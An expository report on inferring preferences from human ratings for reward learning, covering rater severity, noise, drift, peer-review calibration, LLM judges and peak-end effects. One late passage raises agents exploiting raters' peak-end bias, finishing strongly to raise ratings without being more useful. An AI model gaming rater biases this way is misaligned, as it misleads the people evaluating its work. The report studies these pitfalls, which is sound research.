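King and colleagues state two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. It fails if someone would require more influence to describe herself as having "a lot of say" than to describe Alison that way. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. *Slipping Anchor?* (2011) tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their physical and mental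 functioning, and rejected both. A weaker test that relied on fewer assumptions did not reject response consistency.

The requirement of vignette equivalence is a serious obstacle when ratings express what people want. Owners who want speed and owners who want care see the same broken cup in a recording, but it matters more to those who want care. The recording is a valid anchor only if it has the same utility for both groups.

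A 12-minute run with one broken cup would work under the two reward functions from the start of this report. It is worth 12 − 12 − 2 = −2 to the owner who wants speed and 12 − 6 − 8 = −2 to the owner who wants care. But the designer must already know both reward functions to find this run. The run is also so bad that a strict owner would give it a 1 about 92% of the time and a lenient owner about 62% of the time, so a single rating of it is little evidence of how severe the owner is.

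Benjamin and colleagues avoid the influence of tastes by asking about simple images, such as how dark a circle is. About 3,350 people answered 18 calibration questions, some visual and some vignettes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's, so a shift and a stretch described the differences between people well. People who gave high numbers to these questions also tended to report higher wellbeing.

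A person who rates circles strictly may not rate her life, or a chatbot, strictly. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to different kinds of questions, so a correction based on circles would leave the rest. It would still have a large effect on some results, since adjusting for scale use and random error removed more than half of the apparent inequality in wellbeing. The adjustment hardly changed how life satisfaction varied between demographic groups, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

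### Strict, or wanting something else?

An owner who wants speed may be very strict, with cut-points two units above those first assumed for the kitchen robot. She values the fast run at 1, while an owner who wants care and has the original cut-points values it at −1. Relative to each owner's cut-points, these values are in the same position, so the two owners give the fast run each rating with the same probability.

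Ratings of the slow run distinguish the two owners, because the one who wants care gives it a 5 half the time, while the strict one who wants speed gives it a 1 about 82% of the time. Severity lowers all of a person's ratings, but a different preference lowers some and raises others. To tell severity from preference, a developer needs each rater to score items that differ in the features people may disagree about.

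Rasch models can detect such patterns with an extra term for each combination of rater and question. When Sachdeva and Boudol added these terms, 30 of the 90 differed significantly from zero. The language models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, and were generally more reluctant to report dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Judging from individual examples, they appeared to read the questions about extreme speech more literally than people did. Subtracting one number per language model would not remove this difference in interpretation. Their severity also depended on which group a comment was about.

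However varied the items are, we still can't tell from the ratings whether an owner gets less utility from every run or is a stricter rater, because ratings don't fix the zero of the utility scale. This makes no difference to what the robot should do for her, but it matters when a company has to decide which of two dissatisfied customers to help first.

The stretch is similarly ambiguous. Someone who rates everything between 2 and 4 may avoid the ends of the scale or may not care much. Dividing by the stretch treats every narrow range as a habit, so it gives people who care a little the same influence as people who care a lot.

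Scientific peer review offers some evidence on how much disagreement is really a matter of severity. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale from NeurIPS 2014, a leading machine-learning conference that they had chaired. They divided each score into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general offset, and whatever was particular to that reviewer's view of that paper:

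*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the particular view. The offset, or severity, accounted for about 9% of the total variance. Correcting it perfectly would have left the particular view, a source of disagreement five times as large. Cortes and Lawrence call the particular view subjective opinion, but it also includes carelessness and misreading, which cannot be separated from opinion because nobody reviewed the same paper twice.

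They had also sent 166 papers to two separate committees, whose average scores had a correlation of 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, whose variances imply a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviews. But each committee used at least three reviewers per paper, and the same variances imply about 0.75 for averages of three independent reviews. The committees therefore agreed less than the model predicts, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which made their shared opinion look like the paper's quality.

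### Disagreement that severity can't explain

Comparisons can also separate the two explanations. A strict owner and a lenient owner with the same preferences will choose the same run from any pair, apart from errors. If two people consistently make opposite choices, they want different things or are judging by different criteria.

Developers often don't know who made each comparison or what criterion they used. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. They show that a Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled comparisons ranks each item by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an election rule, and can neglect a minority whom the outcome strongly affects.

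Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that can tell students about a grant for people with low incomes. Suppose including this information lowers utility by 1 for each of the 80% of students with high incomes and raises it by 20 for each of the others. Average utility rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out. They prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind aren't always enough to determine which item has the higher average utility.

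Regression on the students' utilities would give the right answer, but ratings could supply those utilities only if everyone used the scale the same way. Correcting for differences in scale use can do harm here. Students with low incomes would give more extreme ratings because the information matters more to them. A model that treated this as a difference in scale use would shrink their ratings and could reproduce the majority's verdict.

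Distributional preference learning doesn't try to recover the missing information, but measures how much it matters. Instead of one reward for each answer, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* is

Φ[(μₐ − μ_b)/√(σₐ² + σ_b²)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *x*. The share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain is

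*r*² = Var(μ)/[Var(μ) + average σ²]

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 when they combined the two without labels to distinguish them. The lower value correctly indicated that the raters were not all using the same criterion.

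A low *r*² doesn't prove that raters want different things, because random errors also increase σ. The fall from at least 0.77 to 0.53 is more informative than any of the values alone, but a developer with a single mixed dataset can't make that comparison. The developer can still use the estimated spread to make a reward model more cautious. After ordinary training on the combined data, a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of tests with prompts designed to elicit harm. Judging each answer by the low end of its estimated distribution reduced this to 13% in one version of the method, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

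### When a correction makes things worse

John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that adjusting for differences between reviewers was generally "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018) quote him in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* and offer two explanations: real differences in scale use are more complicated than the usual models allow, and each reviewer scores too few papers to estimate even a simple correction.

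The variances from NeurIPS 2014 show how strong the second effect can be. If a chair estimates a reviewer's offset from the reviewer's average score on four papers, that average would have a variance of about (1.28 + 1.27)/4 = 0.64 even if all reviewers were equally severe, because some get better papers or happen to like theirs more. Subtracting the average to remove an offset with a variance of 0.24 therefore adds more error than it removes. The error added and the error removed are equal at about eleven papers per reviewer.

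A hierarchical model avoids most of this damage by making a smaller correction. With the same variances and four papers per reviewer, it would attribute about 27% of a reviewer's unusual average to severity, or more if other reviewers' scores showed how good the papers were. With 80 papers, the share would be 88%. Workloads like these occur in practice. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) simulates a Swiss grant competition in which each reviewer scores 80 proposals, and a computer science conference in which each scores five papers.

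Correction can also help with very few scores if severity varies enough. In simulations with three reviews per paper, *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) subtracted each reviewer's average and divided by the spread of their scores. This produced considerably less error than using the raw scores. However, the simulated reviewers differed only by a shift and a stretch, which the correction was designed to remove.

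Wang and Shah ask what is possible without any such assumption. In their model, each reviewer can convert quality into a score by any rule that gives better items higher scores. Many researchers believe that only the order of each reviewer's scores is then informative. If two reviewers each score a different item, there is no order to use, and it seems that one can only guess which item is better.

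Always choosing the item with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. Suppose qualities lie between 0 and 1, a strict reviewer reports them exactly, and a lenient reviewer adds 1. The lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so if the items are assigned at random, the choice is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every fixed rule does no better than guessing in some cases. Even with many reviewers, choosing the item with the higher mean or median score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing.

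A rule that includes some chance does. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

[1 + *w*(gap)]/2

where *w* is any function that rises with the gap between the scores, such as gap/(1 + gap). Suppose the items have qualities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, and the rule chooses correctly with probability 0.81. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.2, and the rule chooses correctly with probability 0.36. On average it is right 58% of the time. It works because the gap is larger when severity and quality point in the same direction.

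When the reviewers are well calibrated, this rule is less accurate than choosing the item with the higher score. If both reviewers reported the exact qualities, the higher-scored item would always be the better one, but the rule would choose it only 69% of the time. In Wang and Shah's simulations, the setting that did best with one biased reviewer made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and about 25% fewer when there was no bias. A developer with any reasonable knowledge of how raters use the scale could do much better.

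Five-level ratings don't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, since a reviewer can give the same score to two items of different quality. The theorem also assumes that all reviewers want the same thing, and so agree about which item is better, although they can differ in any way in how they use the scale.

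## How noise and inconsistent answers affect the inference

Even a single rater does not use the scale in exactly the same way every time. The ordered-response model allows for this by adding independent random noise to each rating. Many inconsistencies are random in this way, but others shift a whole series of ratings in the same direction, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

### Slips, drift, order and the way of asking

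Independent slips, such as the owner pressing the wrong button or looking away as the cup falls, widen the posterior but average out over many ratings. With logistic noise and the usual cut-points (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), 100 ratings give the utility of a middling run to within about 0.18, and 400 ratings to within 0.09.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the rater's standards. An owner who has got used to a clean kitchen may start giving 3s to runs she would once have given 4s. Her cut-points have risen, but a model with fixed cut-points will estimate that the runs have got worse.

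A rating can also depend on what the rater rated just before. Suppose a good run makes her stricter with the next one, so that her cut-points rise by 0.3 times the utility of the previous run. Run A is worth 0.5 and always follows an excellent run worth 2. Run B is worth 0 and always follows a terrible run worth −2. She then rates A as if it were worth −0.1 and B as if it were worth 0.6. Repeating the runs in the same order would only strengthen the false inference that B is better. In a random order, the previous run's influence would vary, almost like an independent slip.

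Different ways of asking may bring out different preferences. Suppose the owner's ratings imply a penalty of 4 points per broken cup, while her comparisons imply 8. If a model uses a single penalty to explain both, and the two sources are equally precise, its estimate will be near 6. The margin of error will shrink towards zero as data accumulate, even though neither the ratings nor the comparisons support a penalty of 6.

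### A standard that rises halfway through

Suppose the robot works fast for the first half of a trial and slowly for the second half. To this owner, a fast run is worth 0 and a slow run 0.5, so the robot should work slowly. Halfway through, all her cut-points rise by one unit. A slow run now gets the ratings that a run worth −0.5 would have got before, and the average rating falls from 3.00 to 2.62. If her cut-points had stayed the same, the average would have risen to 3.38.

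A model with fixed cut-points therefore estimates that slow runs are worse by 0.5. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of ratings of each kind of run. The table shows the posterior probability that slow runs are better, assuming a flat prior and that each rating comes up as often as expected.

| Ratings of each kind of run | Belief in "slow is better" if standards are steady | Belief if standards rise by one unit |
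|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |
| 400 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

With 10 ratings of each kind, the model is wrong but unsure. With 400, it is wrong and almost certain.

The order of the runs causes the error. If the robot had mixed fast and slow runs throughout, the rise would have lowered the estimated utility of both kinds of run by about half a unit and left the difference between them at about 0.5. But developers often can't mix early and late behaviour, because a system improves as it trains. If raters' standards rise with the system's quality, their ratings will understate how much it has improved.

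### How often people repeat their own answers

The simplest way to measure inconsistency is to ask the same person about the same item twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, did this with 90 crowdworkers. The workers judged 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then judged the same clips again without being told they were repeats. Half the workers judged each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

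The workers with two options repeated their answer 76.3% of the time. Those with the number scale gave the same number 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Random answers spread evenly over the options would match 50% of the time on the two-option scale and come within two points about 40% of the time on the number scale. The finer scale therefore doesn't seem to make people less consistent, although it makes small inconsistencies visible.

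Yu and colleagues also found drift within a session that lasted about half an hour. When workers rated the same clips twice, 27 of the 45 using the number scale gave significantly different ratings the second time, as did 15 of the 45 choosing between two options. In both groups, more than half of the workers became more generous. Because the clips were the same, the change must have come from the workers. The test could not detect effects of order because the clips came in the same order both times, so a clip that looked good only because it followed a bad one would have looked good again.

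*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compares ratings with direct choices in machine translation. Sixteen people rated translations from German into English on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between pairs of translations. There were 800 translations, or 400 pairs, and a quarter of them appeared twice. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

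| | Five-point ratings | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters after adjusting for scale use | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Agreement between raters after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |

People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when choosing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. The last row shows a larger advantage for ratings, which a later summary, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), presents as the main result. Kreutzer and colleagues found that advantage after keeping only 8 of the 16 people who gave ratings and 5 of the 14 who chose, and they applied a different threshold to each group.

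The ratings were still good enough to learn from. A reward model trained on the adjusted ratings ranked translations better than one trained on the choices, judged by how closely the translations matched human ones. Using it to train the translation system improved the translations. But an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to translated product titles failed, which Kreutzer and colleagues attribute to unreliable ratings.

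Judgements of chatbots also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of two answers after three days, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Independent noise would produce this pattern, because reversing a stronger preference requires a larger error, but 75 comparisons are too few to establish how far apart the two rates are.

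Other repeated ratings are harder to explain as noise around a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person had scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They argue that people often have no preference about such content but answer anyway because they are asked.

Random clicks can easily look like a real preference in an ordered-response model. A rater who clicks at random gives each of the five levels 20% of the time. A rater with a settled view that a run is middling gives them 18%, 20%, 24%, 20% and 18% of the time, assuming logistic noise and the usual cut-points. After 100 random clicks, the model's estimate will be a middling utility with a margin of 0.18. Ratings of several runs would help distinguish the two raters, because random clicks do not depend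 on the run.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at how people rated the harmfulness, from 0 to 100, of pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it.

They argue that richer noise models can't solve the problem, partly because less consistent people gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing these people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But random clicking could also produce this link if most of the requests were harmful, because it pulls a person's average towards the middle of the scale. A noise model that includes random clicks could account for that, but not for people who respond to the wording itself, because their answers would repeat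 whenever the wording did.

### When ratings contradict rankings

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of language models, is the best-known evidence that ratings and comparisons conflict. People rated individual answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better of two answers, with ties allowed. The study then checked, in 500 pairs, whether the higher-rated answer was also the preferred one. According to the paper's text, the two disagreed in 58% of pairs for people and 59.4% for the AI judge GPT-3.5, which judged 42,000 pairs, but the paper's tables swap the two figures.

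Most of these disagreements involve a tie. For people, the 500 pairs divide as follows.

| Relation between ratings and direct choice | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer preferred, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but one answer preferred directly | 27.5% |
| Ratings differ, but a tie in the direct choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% |

A tie in ratings doesn't contradict a preference, since two answers of different quality can get the same rating. Only the last row shows reversals, which make up about a third of the pairs in which both methods produced a winner.

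It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the change of method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's direct choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and direct choices in the table is 63.1%, so ratings matched direct choices about as closely as one person's choices matched the majority's.

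They also found that the answers in inconsistent pairs were closer in quality, which is what independent noise would produce. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI judges that compared how easy texts were for students. The judges' inconsistent verdicts were concentrated on texts that teachers had ranked close together, though every judge was also inconsistent on some that teachers had ranked far apart.

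Noise may not fully explain why ratings and comparisons disagree. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they rate and when they compare. That would shift the posterior, as in the example of the two penalties for a broken cup, but their evidence on the direction of the shift is mixed. According to the paper's summary, raters favoured denser answers, but in one of its worked examples, raters marked the denser answer down and the people making comparisons liked it.

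They then tested whether collecting ratings or rankings affects the resulting reward model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, a small language model wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best. People then compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The ranking-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and answers chosen at random won 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead of comparing them, the rating-trained model improved on random choice by 5 points and the ranking-trained model by about 4.

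Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback, but their evidence supports this only for rankings. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the ratings did not distinguish the two models. The ranking-trained model also learned from more judgements (46,500 against 24,600), which may explain its lead when evaluated by rankings.

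A later study had the same people rate and compare the same items, though it measured agreement between people rather than contradictions within one person. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brushwork. Five experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 and compared it with others of its type. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, the experts' agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher for comparisons even with equal numbers of each.

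They then used the comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings on which experts agreed most to fix the scale. Two statistical methods gave nearly identical scores when the scale was fixed this way, but substantially different scores when it wasn't. This suggests that ratings and comparisons of the same items can mostly be reconciled, at least among experts who share criteria.

### AI judges that change between versions

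A language model's rating standards can change in a single update. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, and compared successive versions of the same product.

| Version change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
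| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. Because the essays were the same, a developer who scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 would see a drop of 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so the direction of a shift isn't predictable. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one commercial service, so some of the shifts may come from how that service ran the models.

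Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't remove its bias, which remained in the average of three scores. Repeated calls reduce independent errors, but nine of the twelve judges made few of these, since a single score from them was already highly reproducible.

Comparing each judge with people on a small set of essays works better. Subtracting the average difference on ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which a single correction per judge can't remove. A developer can detect a change of version by having both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100. All 110,571 calls in the study cost about $460, so the human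 scores are likely to be the main expense.

### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

A model can also assume the right kind of noise but the wrong amount. After the owner gave the fast run a 4, the probability that she wanted speed was 70%. It would have been 92% if the model had assumed half as much noise, and only 56% if it had assumed twice as much. An owner who wants care gives that run a 4 about one time in nine. When this happens, a designer who underestimated the noise is badly misled, while one who overestimated it learns little from the rating.

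Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied this asymmetry for demonstrations, comparisons and stops in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). They assume that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × return). When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always chooses the best option. Many earlier methods set β to 1 for every kind of feedback.

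One can prove that if the person never errs, the true reward function fits the data at least as well as any other, whatever β the designer assumes (a higher β means less noise). If the person does make a mistake, the probability the model assigns to it under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too little noise is therefore more harmful than assuming too much. Simulations in small grid environments gave the same result.

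The remedy they tested is to measure β first. They gave simulated people a known goal, fitted β to a few of their answers, and then used that value to learn an unknown goal. This worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen, because no amount of random noise resembled that behaviour well enough.

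In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It did not harm learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues did not test ratings, but the result probably carries over to methods that combine ratings with other feedback. Baur and colleagues' corruption test added independent noise to ratings without giving the model any information about it, but did not test drift.

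### Remedies and their cost

The easiest protection is to shuffle the items, which turns much of the effect of order and drift into ordinary noise. This takes almost no work when the items already exist, but a developer can't shuffle runs that the robot has yet to perform.

Repeated items can then show how far standards have moved. In the example of the rising cut-points, suppose the owner has rated 100 fast runs and then 100 slow ones, and the model assigns a 98% probability to the wrong answer, that fast runs are better. If she also rates recordings of 25 fast runs in the second half, the designer can compare fast and slow runs under the same standard. This adds an eighth to the number of ratings and raises the probability that slow runs are better from 2% to 89%. However, the 100 ratings from the first half no longer help with this comparison unless the designer knows something about how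 far her standards are likely to have moved.

A model with movable cut-points can include such knowledge. Suppose the designer expects any shift in her standards between the halves to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without repeated items, the model then gives a 19% probability that slow runs are better, instead of 2%, so it still favours the wrong answer but is no longer confident in it. If her standards had stayed the same, allowing for a shift would have lowered that probability from 98% to 81%. Even unlimited ratings could not raise it above 84%, because they can't separate a change in her standards from a difference between the runs.

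Yu and colleagues tried a simpler method of following a rater's standards. It sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group, updates the groups as new ratings arrive, and gives more weight to ratings that clearly belong to one group. On a task where returns could range from −50 to 14, robots trained this way scored on average 5.1 points higher than robots trained on the raw ratings and 4.2 points higher than robots trained on "good" and "bad" labels. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from correcting drift.

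Kreutzer and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters. A less drastic option is to estimate each rater's noise level and give noisier raters less weight, since a rater with twice the noise provides about a quarter as much information per rating. Estimating the noise level requires repeated items or many ratings per person. Even if judgements were recorded exactly, 25 repeated pairs would determine it only to within about 14%, and rounding to five levels makes the estimate less precise. A rater who consistently misreads the question will also appear very reliable.

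*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) includes another personal setting in the posterior. Users move a slider to show how much they prefer one robot path to another. The setting is how large a difference a user requires before pushing the slider to the end, and the model estimates it along with what the user wants. The model treats everything else as independent normal noise, including features that matter to the user but are missing from the model, which is risky. If fast runs are always loud and loudness is missing from the model, a user who hates loud runs will rate every fast run lower, and the model may infer that she dislikes speed.

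A model that assumes heavy-tailed noise is less affected by a single gross error. Suppose a run is worth −3 under one hypothesis and 3 under another, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the owner accidentally gives the run a 5. With normal noise, this rating multiplies the odds in favour of the higher value by about 275,000. With logistic noise, it multiplies them by about 3,300. If the model also assumes that 2% of ratings are random clicks, no single rating can change the odds between any two hypotheses by more than a factor of 246.

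Heavy tails also reduce the influence of ratings that are surprising but correct. They don't help against drift, because after the owner's standards have risen, each of her ratings is only a little lower than it would have been, so none looks like an outlier.

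## Whether ratings of actions and ratings of outcomes reveal the same preference

Two owners can want the same thing, have the same cut-points and make no rating errors, yet rate the same run differently. Suppose a robot can take a safe option worth +2 to its owner, or a gamble with a 20% chance of +10 and an 80% chance of −5. The gamble is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 on average, so the robot should take the safe option. It gambles anyway and wins. One owner gives the run a 5 because she gained 10 points. The other gives it a 2 because the gamble was worth less on average than the safe option.

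The first owner rated the return, while the second rated the decision. An owner may also rate only the ending. If she comes home to a clean kitchen, she doesn't know how long the robot took, so a model that assumes she rates returns will infer that she doesn't mind delay. Or she may rate the run as she remembers it, which can differ from what happened.

### Learning from a lucky win

Suppose both owners have cut-points at −4, −1, 1 and 5, but one applies them to the return and the other to the expected value of the robot's choice.

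| Run | Return | Expected value of the choice | Outcome rater | Decision rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, won | +10 | −2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gamble, lost | −5 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe option | +2 | +2 | 4 | 4 |

A designer who assumes that the decision rater is rating returns would infer from her 2 for the win that winning is worth between −4 and −1 to her. The robot would then refuse the gamble even if the chance of winning rose to three in five, which would make the gamble worth +4 on average.

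The opposite mistake is to treat the outcome rater's 5 as a rating of the decision. One lucky run then makes gambling look excellent, which can make the robot reckless. More runs would correct this, because four in five of them get a 1. But they wouldn't help with a gamble that gains 6 nine times in ten and loses 100 otherwise. That gamble loses 4.6 on average, yet most runs get a 5, and an occasional 1 doesn't show how large the loss was.

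Real raters mix the two kinds of judgement. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* revisits an experiment from 1988 in which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people think better of a decision if it turned out well. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes one of the original scenarios, in which a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average if they read that the operation succeeded and 0.88 if they read that the patient died. Yet the decision was better in the version where the patient died, because the stated risk of death was 2%, compared with 8% in the version where he survived.

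### One score for many steps

The gamble was a single action, but most runs contain many actions, and one rating of a run constrains only their total value. Suppose a robot clears the plates, wipes the table and loads the dishwasher, for a return of 6. The three jobs could be worth 2 each, or 6, 0 and 0, or 10, −2 and −2.

Runs that combine the jobs differently can reveal how much each job is worth. If clearing and wiping together are worth 5, clearing and loading 4, and wiping and loading 3, then clearing must be worth 3, wiping 2 and loading 1. If the robot always wipes the table after clearing it, even many runs will reveal only the sum of those two values. Ratings make the task harder because each rating gives only a range for a run's total value.

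*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) solves such equations by least squares, as El Asri and colleagues did. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) study scores with several levels in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*. They prove that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs if the runs are varied enough. This guarantee weakens as the runs become more alike.

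Their model scores features of the whole run instead of adding up scores for each step, so it can represent an owner who forgives one broken cup but not two. The best next action may then depend on everything the robot has done so far, which often makes it too hard to compute in long tasks. Their model also treats the rating levels as unordered categories when fitting the ratings. They tested it only in simulated grids.

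According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language-model agents, developers still usually score the final result and spread that score over the whole trajectory. An agent that makes nine useless searches and one useful one gets the same credit for all ten, and only many other runs can show which kind of search helps. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes an alternative called *return decomposition*, which trains a model to give each step its own reward so that the rewards add up to the run's score. This gives the agent more detailed guidance, but where the runs don't vary, how the score is divided among the steps still depends on the model's assumptions.

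### What the rater remembers

Adding up steps may also be a poor description of how people rate. *From Experience to Memory* recounts a 1993 study in which people watched short film clips and moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. Their later ratings of each clip depended mostly on its most intense moment and its final moments, a pattern psychologists call the *peak-end rule*. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes another early experiment, in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, people did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. They tended to choose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many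 studies and found that the peak-end effect was large, and stronger than the effect of duration.

Suppose one run earns a reward of 2 on each of five steps and another earns 0, 0, 5, 0 and 3. The first has the higher return, 10 against 8. But a rater who averages the rewards of the best and last steps values the first run at 2 and the second at 4. A robot trained on her ratings would learn to save a high-reward step for the end.

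There is only a little evidence on whether people rate AI this way. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), crowdworkers rated each of a chatbot's replies and then the whole conversation. The later replies predicted the overall score more strongly, perhaps because people remember them better or because a bad ending makes the whole conversation worse. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), people watched a video of a virtual robot and said how much of 1,000 yen they would give it. They offered 512 yen on average after a video with a positive peak and ending, and 409 yen after one with a negative peak and ending. The videos affected people's generosity, but the study did not ask them to rate the robot's behaviour.

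The rule may matter less for routine chores such as clearing a table, which is more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in cold water. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the rule weakens over several weeks and that people's average feeling best predicted how they evaluated ordinary days.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) tried to reduce the effect by looping each video with no time limit, so that people could review every part. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) instead proposed a reward model with a hidden state, which can represent how a rater's impression builds up over a run.

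*Alignment in Time* (2026) suggests using the peak-end rule by having AI agents put extra computation into recovering from their worst moments and finishing well. Its evidence comes from simulations and experiments with language models. If raters overvalue endings by mistake, this could raise an agent's ratings without making it more useful. But an owner may also care about how she remembers a run, and her rating doesn't show whether it reflects that preference or a mistake.

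### What short clips leave out

Short clips, like the one- and two-second clips White and colleagues used, reduce both problems because the rater has less to forget and a low score points to a few actions instead of hundreds. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) judges individual replies for similar reasons, arguing that a score for a whole conversation dilutes the effect of the few replies that decided whether the user was satisfied.

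A short clip doesn't show what happens after it ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, compares two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

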